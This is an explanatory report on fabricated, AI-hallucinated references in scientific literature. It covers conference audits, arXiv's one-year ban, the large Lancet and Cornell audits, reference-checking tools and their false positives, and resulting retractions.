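One case on the list fits that explanation well. A paper on automated scientific discovery cited "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", by Mehdi Azabou and others. No such paper exists, and the arXiv number leads to an unrelated one. The authors told GPTZero that something had gone wrong in generating the reference and that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper by Azabou and different co-authors. The claim therefore had a source, but readers could not have found it from the reference.

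The explanation is less convincing for a paper on measuring language models' uncertainty, which has 13 faulty references. According to Shmatko and colleagues, the conference's policy makes hallucinated citations grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. The board announced neither in its statement. In a sarcastically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) wrote that computer scientists were debating whether to retract the papers, let their authors correct them, or reject such papers without review in future.

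### How the references combine real and false details

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorted the 100 references by type of fault, giving each a main category and a second one.

| Category | What is wrong | Main fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No detail matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
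| Partial corruption | Real and false details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Hijacked identifier | A valid link or number leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder | The model left a blank unfilled, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Plausible title | The title suits the field but belongs to no paper | 1 | 63 |

One fake reference convincingly mixes real and invented details. It credits Claudia Goldin, who won a Nobel prize for her work on women's employment and pay, with an article called "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" in the *American Economic Review* in 2014. The journal is real and the title sounds like her work, but she wrote nothing with that title. The volume and page numbers belong to an unrelated article.

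Another reference combines details from three real papers. Most of the author names come from one, the title ("Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference") from a second and the arXiv number from a third. To catch the error, a program has to check that all the details belong to the same paper.

Ansari assigned two fault categories to each of the 100 references, so a reference could hardly have had only one fault. Ansari nevertheless emphasises that all of them had more than one, and describes this as a layered strategy of deception. A simpler explanation is that a language model picks names, titles and journals that often occur with the topic, and these are the ones a reviewer expects to see.

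The categories also overlap. Ansari counts the Mineclip reference as a total fabrication, though its first author is real and the reference is a garbled citation of a real paper. Only one person sorted the references, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

Ansari also suggests that a model learned one of the invented references from an earlier preprint. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so they are probably two versions of the same work. If so, the authors may have reused their old reference list.

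### Why several reviewers missed them

The board had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but one published paper on robot navigation contains two references by "Firstname Lastname and Others". Spotting these placeholder names requires no knowledge of the field, so the reviewers probably did not read the reference list. Adding reviewers helps little if none of them checks the references.

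Reviewers elsewhere also admit that they don't check references thoroughly. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the respondents who review papers, 76.7% said this. Xu's team needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references from published papers by hand. A reviewer with several papers to read, each with 40 references, can't check them that way.

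A quick look would not expose most of the fabrications anyway. Ansari says a hurried reviewer might ask whether the title suits the subject, whether the link works and whether the names are familiar. The reference to Goldin has a suitable title and a famous author. A reviewer who knows the cited literature very well might notice that a cited paper does not exist, but conferences often assign reviewers papers on unfamiliar topics.

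GPTZero's list may make reviewers look worse than they are, because it leaves out the fake references that reviewers caught. Organisers of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) report that reviewers there spotted many nonexistent references, which led to the rejection of the papers that cited them. Authors can also revise a paper after acceptance, so some NeurIPS reviewers may never have seen the faulty references.

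### Whether NeurIPS was exceptional

Other conferences had the same problem, and some had more of it. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on how computers process human language. The table compares its results with those of GPTZero and of Xu and colleagues.

| Papers | Number checked | With a faulty reference | Share |
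|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| NAACL, ACL and EMNLP 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% |
| NAACL 2025 | 1,929 | 35 | 1.8% |
| ACL 2025 | 4,510 | 86 | 1.9% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |
| Eight AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | 56,381 | 604 | 1.1% |

Sakai and colleagues extracted about 740,000 references and found 4,104, in 2,950 papers, that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference but matched no title in four databases. They then searched for the works by hand, moving on to the next paper once they found a faulty reference. They confirmed at least one faulty reference in 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged. Most of the other flags came from misread PDFs and similar errors.

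Papers with more flagged references were generally more likely to have a faulty one. The program found one flag in some papers, and 5% of those had a faulty reference, compared with 61% of papers with four flags and all ten papers with nine or more. A conference with limited time could start with the papers that have several flags, but it would miss many cases if it stopped there, since 123 of the 295 papers with a faulty reference had only one flag.

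The share of affected papers nearly doubled between ACL in the summer of 2025 and EMNLP in November. EMNLP accounts for more than half of the 295 affected papers. In its main programme, 3.3% of papers were affected, so less selective workshops do not explain its high rate.

The EMNLP and NeurIPS counts are both minimums. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned certain sources, while GPTZero checked all kinds of references but published only part of what it found. The figures therefore do not show that EMNLP was three times worse than NeurIPS.

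GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated references in submissions to ICLR 2026 before the conference had decided which papers to accept. According to Ansari, reviewers had given some of the affected papers an average score of 8 out of 10. Papers with such scores stood a good chance of acceptance.

A much smaller field shows the same trend. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for references with fabricated details in papers on teaching computing published since 2021. At the field's main American conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, they verified 3 such references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The number of affected papers rose less steeply, from three to seven, or 2.3% of the 2026 papers. With numbers this small, one careless author can change the total. A single paper at a British conference contained seven of the 30 fabricated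 references the team found across the field.

Thirteen of the 30 references cited works that do not exist. The other 17 gave a real title but listed at least some authors who were invented or had not written the work. One of these gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI and programming lessons but named three prominent researchers who did not write it. The DOI link leads to the right paper, so a reader who follows it may not notice the wrong names.

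Denny and colleagues found no verified case from before 2025, which points to AI as the cause. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers in 2020–2024 and in 1.61% in 2025. Their test is looser because it counts any cited work that nobody could trace by title, whether a person or a program made the error. Some of the papers with invalid references predate ChatGPT, so the increase is better evidence of AI's effect than the total.

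Suspicious references often have innocent explanations. Denny's team examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and the database was wrong. For example, the database had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".

### How the errors get into a reference list

Most scientists now paste BibTeX entries into a file instead of typing out their references, and software formats the list. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of authors admitted copying such entries without checking them, and 87.2% of respondents used AI tools in their work. An entry from a publisher's website is normally safe to copy, but one from a chatbot may be fabricated, and a fabricated entry looks like all the others once it is in the file.

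A colleague may then reuse the file, or a later author may copy the entry from the published paper. Xu's team found the same errors spreading from one paper to another. Sakai and colleagues warn that Google Scholar and reference managers can also supply hallucinated entries, so an author can publish a reference made up by AI without having used AI. They therefore oppose punishing authors automatically and would rather give them a tool to check their references before submission.

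The survey is small, and its 41.5% represents 39 of 94 people. They were reporting their own carelessness, which they may have understated. The survey also does not show how many of the copied entries were false.

### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors who submit unchecked AI output will lose access to the server for a year. He wrote on X that each author is responsible for the whole paper, however it was produced. arXiv still lets researchers write with AI if they disclose it.

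The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model had written. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Dietterich's examples include hallucinated references and remarks left by the model, such as an offer to change a summary or an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv uses a program to find suspect papers, and readers can report others. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports that arXiv's moderation catches only a fraction of hallucinated references.

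Officials have differed on what happens after the one-year ban. Dietterich said that a banned author's papers must then first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this condition in some cases and typically lifts it after three such papers. Authors can appeal.

All co-authors normally share the penalty if they agreed to have their names on the paper. If one member of a collaboration of thousands of physicists posted a bad manuscript, arXiv would first leave the collaboration to deal with that person. It might then suspend that person, but would not suspend the others.

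### For and against the ban

Dietterich suggested in an interview with Nature that authors who skip a check as simple as confirming that a reference exists may have skipped others too. The editor of Cureus apparently reasoned the same way when retracting the paper that cited bixonimania. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because academia has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. She sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell authorship of papers.

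Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks the punishment is out of proportion. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* he compares the offence to speeding, which he says should not carry the death penalty. He says using a chatbot for references does not make someone a failed or deceptive scholar. Other academics abused him online for saying so.

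The Mineclip reference tests both positions. The authors had a real source in mind, and we can't judge their experiments by the mistake. But none of them had opened the link, which is the kind of neglect Dietterich describes. A correction would fix the paper. A year's ban for every author seems harsh for one such entry, but much easier to justify for a paper with 13. GPTZero listed only one or two references from 49 of the 53 NeurIPS papers.

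Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI-assisted peer review, objects that banned researchers will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this is no reason to let them post on arXiv. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raises a harder objection. He expects thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references to reach arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge every case and hear the appeals, and if they pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to fear the penalty.

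### What the rules have achieved

Conferences usually penalise the paper instead of barring the author from future submissions.

| Organisation | What triggers a penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year ban for the authors |
| ACL 2026 | A reference to a nonexistent work, whoever invented it | Rejection, even after acceptance |
| NeurIPS 2025 | A hallucinated citation | Possible rejection or revocation |
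| ACM, publisher of the SIGCSE proceedings | Integrity problems caused by AI use | Possible retraction |

ACL's rule is the easiest to apply, because organisers need only show that the work does not exist. arXiv must also show that a model wrote the reference and that nobody checked it. This requirement protects an author who copied an old human error but makes each case slower to decide. For 2026, NeurIPS tells authors in its datasets track that they are fully responsible for their references and must verify them.

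There is little evidence so far that arXiv's ban has changed authors' behaviour. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reported that arXiv banned a group of authors in May, but it gave no number and may have been describing only the announcement. Submissions kept rising, from about 30,000 a month in the spring to 40,363 in September. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month because its volunteer moderators could not keep up, according to Gault (2026). Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received 42,000 papers that month.

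These totals do not prove that the ban failed. Unwanted papers can have accurate references, and authors may be checking more carefully while writing more. Measuring the ban's effect would require comparing the share of new arXiv papers with fabricated references before and after May. Dietterich said in October that arXiv was testing language models for screening papers but was far from using them.

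ACL says it rejected more than 100 accepted papers for fake references during final checks before its 2026 conference. Organisers ran an automatic search on the accepted papers and had senior reviewers confirm each flag. A year earlier, the conference had published 86 papers with such references, by Sakai and colleagues' count. ACL's ethics policy already forbade fake references when the rejected papers were submitted.

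## Counting fabricated references in millions of papers

ACL's organisers had a few thousand accepted papers to check before their 2026 conference. In May of that year, two teams published audits that each covered about 2.5 million papers. Maxim Topaz and his colleagues, whose later test of 26 models is described above, found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers from a little over three years. A team led from Cornell University estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone, across biomedicine and several other fields. The extra fields don't explain the gap, because the Cornell team's rate within biomedicine is about 65 times as high as that of Topaz's team.

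### The Lancet audit

Topaz became interested in the problem after he missed a reference that a chatbot had fabricated. He told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that he had used the chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and had checked every reference, but the editor queried one that turned out not to exist.

His team's letter appeared in The Lancet on 7 May. It covers 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive. The papers contain about 125.6 million references, but the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

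*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how the team counted fabricated references. A program looked up each reference's identification number and compared the official record with the details printed in the paper. Filters removed harmless differences, such as abbreviated titles. The program then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If any of them had the work, the team recorded the error as a wrong identification number; if not, the team counted the reference as fabricated.

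When people checked a sample of the results, 91% were right. If that holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 references cite real works. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
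| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose faster, more than twelvefold by the end of 2025 and about fourteenfold by February 2026, because each affected paper contained more of them on average. The average was about 1.1 in 2023 and about 1.6 by early 2026.

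Most affected papers (2,564 of the 2,810) had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique had 18 among the 30 references checked. The fabricated ones fit the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. The team also found signs of paper mills, such as two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

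The audit can't show who or what made up a given reference. Topaz and his colleagues suspect language models but don't rule out paper mills or changes in what the archive indexes, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers (Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026)), which means they had acted on about 45.

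### Review articles and clinical guidelines

Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had a 57% higher rate than other papers, 16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6. These rates must count affected papers rather than fabricated references, because the audit found 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 overall, and only 11.4 makes sense as an average of the rates for reviews and other papers.

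Topaz gave 林 two reasons for the difference. Reviews have longer reference lists, and researchers are especially likely to use AI when they are summarising a large literature. The longer lists alone would explain the difference if a typical review cites at least 57% more works than other papers do, because each reference in it would then be no more likely to be fabricated.

The higher rate still matters because clinical guideline writers rely on reviews when they advise doctors on treatment. Topaz's co-author Laura-Maria Peltonen warned in a University of Eastern Finland press release that errors could reach patient care unnoticed. Topaz went further in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, saying doctors could be basing treatment on studies that never existed.

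That would take several failures in a row. Systematic reviewers are supposed to read each study and extract its results, and an invented study has none. A fabricated reference is more likely to go unnoticed in a looser review, or in an introduction, where it supports a general statement. Topaz says some of the references have already appeared in systematic reviews, but he told 林 that his team did not follow any patients and cannot measure harm.

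### Measuring a rise instead of judging each reference

The Cornell audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhenyue Zhao, Yihe Wang, Yian Yin and colleagues, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg. They examined 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (life science preprints), SSRN (mostly social science and law) and a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central.

They first searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases, and matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed news articles, government reports and other works that such databases don't normally cover, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. The model then re-extracted the garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched.

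*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes the last step, a search in Google Scholar. Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar listed the paper itself or if at least three other records cited it. Because Google Scholar creates entries from papers' bibliographies, a lower threshold could have let a fabricated reference count as evidence that the cited paper existed.

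Many unmatched references are still genuine, but such failures to match also happened before ChatGPT, and their share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao's team therefore treated only the rise since then as hallucinated:

fabricated references in a month = references that month × (unmatched share that month − unmatched share in November 2022)

If 0.3% of references had no match in 2022 and 0.7% have none now, the estimated share of fabricated references is 0.4%. The actual calculation also allows for changes in which journals and conferences people cite. It gives a total but does not identify which references are fabricated.

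| Source | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate but adds little to the total, because the calculation included relatively few of its references that month. The number for PubMed Central is evidently scaled up from the sample, which is too small to contain so many. The data end in August, so part of the year's total of 146,932 is a forecast, which Zhao's team made by extending the trend to December.

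Something other than AI could have raised the unmatched share, such as more citations of recent work that the databases had not yet indexed. To test this, eight students searched for 100 unmatched references from each of the four sources, without using AI tools. The share they judged nonexistent agreed with the estimate, within the margin of error, for every source. This is the best evidence that the method works, although it rests on only 400 references.

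### Many papers with a few errors each

Zhao's team also found that the rise was mostly spread across many papers with a few unmatched references each, rather than concentrated in a small number of very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. PubMed Central shows the same pattern, as does the Lancet audit, where most affected papers had one or two fabricated references. SSRN is a partial exception, since its share of papers with at least half unmatched rose by 2 points.

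Fabricated references are moderately linked to AI-assisted writing. Zhao and colleagues used Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, on a tenth of arXiv's abstracts. Subfields and individual papers with more AI-written text also had more fabricated references (the correlation across subfields was 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match). This pattern is what one would expect if many authors used AI for both their abstracts and their references, though an AI-polished abstract does not prove that its author also used AI for the references.

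In both audits the steep rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team notes that a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, but that explains at most about half a year of the delay, and the same delay appears on arXiv, which posts papers soon after submission. Zhao's team suggests that fabrication rose sharply when chatbots gained web search and could compile references automatically. They offer no direct evidence, and search usually makes a chatbot less likely to invent a reference.

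### Who makes the errors and who gets the credit

Papers with fabricated references tend to come from less experienced researchers. Zhao's team compared each such paper with another from the same month and field, and counted how much the last-named author had published before 2023. Last-named authors on the papers with fabricated references had published 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. Fabrication was also more common in papers by one author or a small team. A larger team has more people who might notice an unfamiliar title, though it may also include more experienced researchers.

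Zhao and colleagues' figures show that this gap in output had narrowed by 2025, although they write that it had closed. On arXiv, these authors' output relative to the comparison group rose 1.93-fold, from 38% to about 73%. On SSRN it rose from 27% to about 84%, and it came close to equality only in PubMed Central. People who are more likely to make this error are therefore publishing much more than they used to, which could raise the number of fabricated references even if nobody became more careless.

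The names in fabricated references are less likely than those in genuine ones to belong to an identifiable researcher. The researchers who can be identified have 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references, and are slightly more likely to have male names. This isn't surprising, because famous names appear more often in the scientific papers used to train models.

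Being credited with a paper that doesn't exist does little for a researcher's career, but Zhao's team also found that the real references in the affected papers favour prominent authors. If AI suggested those references too, it may be directing real citations towards people who already have many, though authors new to a field might also cite its best-known names without using AI.

Some researchers learn by accident that false references credit them. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature investigation (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), reports that Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who looks for fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named Nature as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said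 that a language model had suggested the faulty reference and that the error did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference in March.

### What moderators and journals let through

Ginsparg's team had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, which outsiders can't see. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were evidently rejecting some of the worst papers, even though they don't normally check references. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to it got through. These figures predate the one-year ban that arXiv announced in May 2026.

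To see whether journals remove fabricated references, the team checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. An estimated 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. More prestigious journals did only slightly better. The most prestigious tenth had clearly lower rates of fabricated references and the least prestigious tenth clearly higher ones, but rates in between varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a consistent trend.

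The 85.3% may make journals look worse than they are, because it covers only published papers and leaves out manuscripts that editors rejected over fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. Grounded AI, a British company that sells a reference checker, says its tool flags roughly ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published work. Journals may therefore stop many fabricated references by rejecting whole papers, while removing few from the papers they accept.

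### Why the biomedical rates differ 65-fold

Two teams looked for fabricated references in papers from PubMed Central. Topaz's team found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about 0.004%, while Zhao's team put the rate at 0.27%.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period behind the rate | January 2023 to February 2026 | August 2025 |
| References checked | Those with a PubMed number | Scholarly works with a title, in journals and other venues cited at least ten times before 2023 |
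| What counts as fabricated | Number and details disagree, and no database has the work | The rise in unmatched titles since November 2022 |
| Result | A list of references | An estimated total |

The dates account for about a threefold difference. The Lancet figure is an average over the whole period, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare. In the last quarter of 2025, the team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of checked references, still only a twentieth of 0.27%.

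Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the PubMed numbers. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, state that a reference needed only a DOI to be included, but Practical Neurology and the librarian Aaron Tay both say it needed a PubMed number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) pointed out that few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, so publishers or the archive probably add most of them by matching references to real papers. A fabricated reference would usually get no number, and the program would skip it. The audit would then mainly catch fabricated references that resemble a real paper closely enough for the software to attach that paper's number, or that include a number supplied by a chatbot.

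The team skipped about 28.5 million references, or 11 to 12 per paper. For Zhao's rate to be right, a little over 1% of these would have to be fabricated. This figure is rough because many of the skipped references cite books and websites that Zhao's team also left out, but it isn't implausible. Checking a random sample of a few thousand of them by hand would largely settle the question.

Topaz's team had to be confident that each reference it counted was fabricated, so its filters presumably discarded some fabricated references along with the genuine ones. Zhao's team could tolerate mistakes about individual references as long as those mistakes were as common in 2022 as in 2025. Zhao's estimate is probably closer to the true rate. The Lancet count is better read as a minimum, but publishers can act on its list of affected papers, which they can't do with an estimated total.

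### Nature's sample

Naddaf and Quill reported a third estimate in April 2026. Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, spread evenly across five large publishers and all their subjects. Its tool scored each publication by how many serious faults its references had and how closely those faults resembled errors that AI makes. The company had learned what those errors look like from 20,000 artificial papers written by two models.

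Nature's journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. Sixty-five had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 publications remained unclear, some because they cited regional journals in other languages. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 contain an invalid reference. This is a count of publications, so it can't be compared directly with Zhao's count of 146,932 references.

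The 65 publications are about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the Lancet audit's share for 2025. The sample covers all subjects, not just biomedicine, but the difference fits the suspicion that the Lancet audit missed many cases. Nature's figure is probably too low as well, because nobody checked by hand the few hundred other publications that the tool rated as risky, and the sample left out smaller publishers, which have less money for checking.

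### The problem of false positives

Topaz told 林 that false positives were the hardest technical problem in the audit. With 97.1 million references, a program that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 1,000 would produce about 97,000 false alarms, 24 times the number of fabricated references the team reported. To keep errors to only 9% of the final list, the whole procedure could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine reference in 270,000.

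The checking tools that authors and editors can download fall far short of that. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 were fabricated or had other serious faults.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
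| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the tool with the fewest false positives flagged 28% of the sound references, and it missed nearly half of the faulty ones. In ordinary papers, a larger share of the flags would be false, because faulty references are much rarer there. If 3 in 1,000 references were fabricated, Hallucinator would catch about 3 of them at the rates in the table, but it would also flag roughly 390 genuine ones. The test is small, and some tools may work better on other kinds of document. HalRef, for example, is designed for papers in ACL format.

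Common causes of false alarms include misread PDFs, gaps in databases, and preprints that were published under a different title. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through another checker. It flagged seven, all of which were real works. In the computing education audit, Denny and colleagues reduced 464 candidates to 30 in their final check by hand.

A tool like this can still save an editor time by narrowing the references to check from fifty to twenty. But editors should not reject a paper based on its flags alone, and a raw count of flags is a poor measure of how common fabrication is.

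### An estimate that fell from 17% to 0.14%

H. Kemal İlter, who studies information systems at Bakırçay University in Turkey, made that mistake and then documented it in unusual detail. In January 2026 he reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers about language models could not be traced. He rechecked the figures after a reader asked about them. In November he replaced the preprint with *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which reports a fabrication rate of 0.14% for the same 50 papers.

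The original program had extracted references from PDFs. Where the PDF lost the space between a DOI and the next word, the program treated both as one identifier, which of course did not work. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references. It had flagged 939 items in all, and the new audit traced what they were:

- 652 were real works that the new program verified automatically
- 42 were real works with a faulty identifier, web pages and similar sources, or items the program could not check
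- 37 needed a check by hand, and none proved to be fabricated
- 208 did not correspond to any reference in the papers

So none of the 939 was a fabricated reference. The original program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter eventually found.

For the new audit he read the reference lists from the papers' source files, where the text is intact. The program verified 8,645 of the 9,281 references, and he reviewed 326 doubtful ones with help from Claude. Nine of the 13 fabrications were distorted versions of real papers, and one of the other four listed "The AI Guy" as an author. One of the nine cited Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 paper, with its correct arXiv number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. An automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine, because the altered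 titles often didn't lead to the real paper.

İlter's rate is well below the 0.39% that Zhao's team estimated for arXiv, even though one would expect more fabrication in AI papers. He gives a margin of error of 0.08% to 0.25%, but this assumes that each reference is independent, and 11 of the 13 fabricated references came from just two papers. A different set of 50 surveys might easily have included none or five such papers, so the real uncertainty is much larger. He also counted only references he could show to be fabricated, and no second person checked his verdicts.

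PDF errors are a smaller problem for Zhao's estimate. The team read about 61% of its arXiv papers from source files and the rest from PDFs. Software that garbles a reference from 2025 would have garbled a similar one from 2021, so subtracting the earlier rate removes most of these errors. İlter's first estimate had no earlier rate to subtract.

### Whether the reference matters to the paper

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "simplistic" in an interview with Retraction Watch because it counts every fabricated reference equally. In an introduction, a reference may support a remark that everyone in the field accepts, and deleting the reference would change nothing. In a review article, the cited studies are the evidence, so an invented study amounts to invented data. Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik argued in a March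 2026 paper that fabricated references should count as research misconduct only when they serve as data in this way.

Topaz largely accepts the distinction. He thinks many of the papers with one or two fabricated references contain honest mistakes by authors who did not check a chatbot's output. The paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30 is different, because removing them would leave little of its evidence.

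Given this objection, a rise from 1 in 2,828 papers to 1 in 277 shows that more authors are failing to check their sources, but not that their findings are wrong. The count is still useful because Dietterich's argument that one skipped check suggests others also applies here, and because a reader who tries to follow a fabricated reference loses time whether or not the claim it supports is important.

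Topaz's team could also have partly answered Hosseini. Nobody can judge the role of 97 million references, but specialists could read the sentences that cite a few hundred of the 4,046 fabricated ones and report how often a conclusion depends on one. They could start with the 246 papers that contain three or more.

Hosseini also thinks the audits measure the easier part of the problem. He is more worried about AI-supplied references that point to real papers but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Zhao's team agrees that real works cited for claims they don't make are more common and harder to detect than fabricated references.

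## After publication: retractions, uncorrected papers and invented authors

On 6 July 2026 PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a short commentary on the ageing brain after its editors noticed references they could not verify. Retraction is still unusual. When the Lancet audit appeared, publishers had corrected or retracted fewer than 2% of the papers in which it found fabricated references. The rest were still online, where people, search engines and chatbots could pick up their errors.

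### A formatting job for Copilot

Iftach Shaked of Ariel University and Dan Frenkel of Tel Aviv University wrote the commentary, which PNAS had published the previous September. They asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references, according to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*. They did not check the result. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references do not appear in any public database. Shaked and Frenkel had also used AI to make a figure, which PNAS forbids unless the research is about the software.

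A reference manager does this task by sending each number to PubMed and copying the title, authors and journal from the matching record. A language model that doesn't look the number up has no record to copy. It can't work out a paper's details from the number itself, and few of PubMed's tens of millions of numbers appear beside their titles often enough in training text for a model to learn the pairing. But the model has learned what a reference looks like, and if it can see the draft it also has the subject, so it can write a plausible reference for every number on the list. Copilot can search the web, but chatbots with search don't always use it.

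A fabricated reference doesn't prove that the author never had a source. Shaked and Frenkel evidently started from real papers, since the papers had PubMed numbers. Deloitte's staff in Australia made much the same mistake when they gave AI tools their draft citations to "complete and format".

### Three journals, three outcomes

In May 2026, the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial there about attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. One reference credited John Skrentny, of the University of California, San Diego, with an article in a journal he says he has never submitted to. The editorial also paraphrased a real article by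 Melanie Baak and her colleagues but attributed the passage to a nonexistent paper by Brendan Cantwell. The reference list credited Baak's article to four other people.

The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three authors for details to verify the references. It retracted the editorial on 12 November because their replies did not address its concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). The errors look like a chatbot's, but the editors have not publicly explained them.

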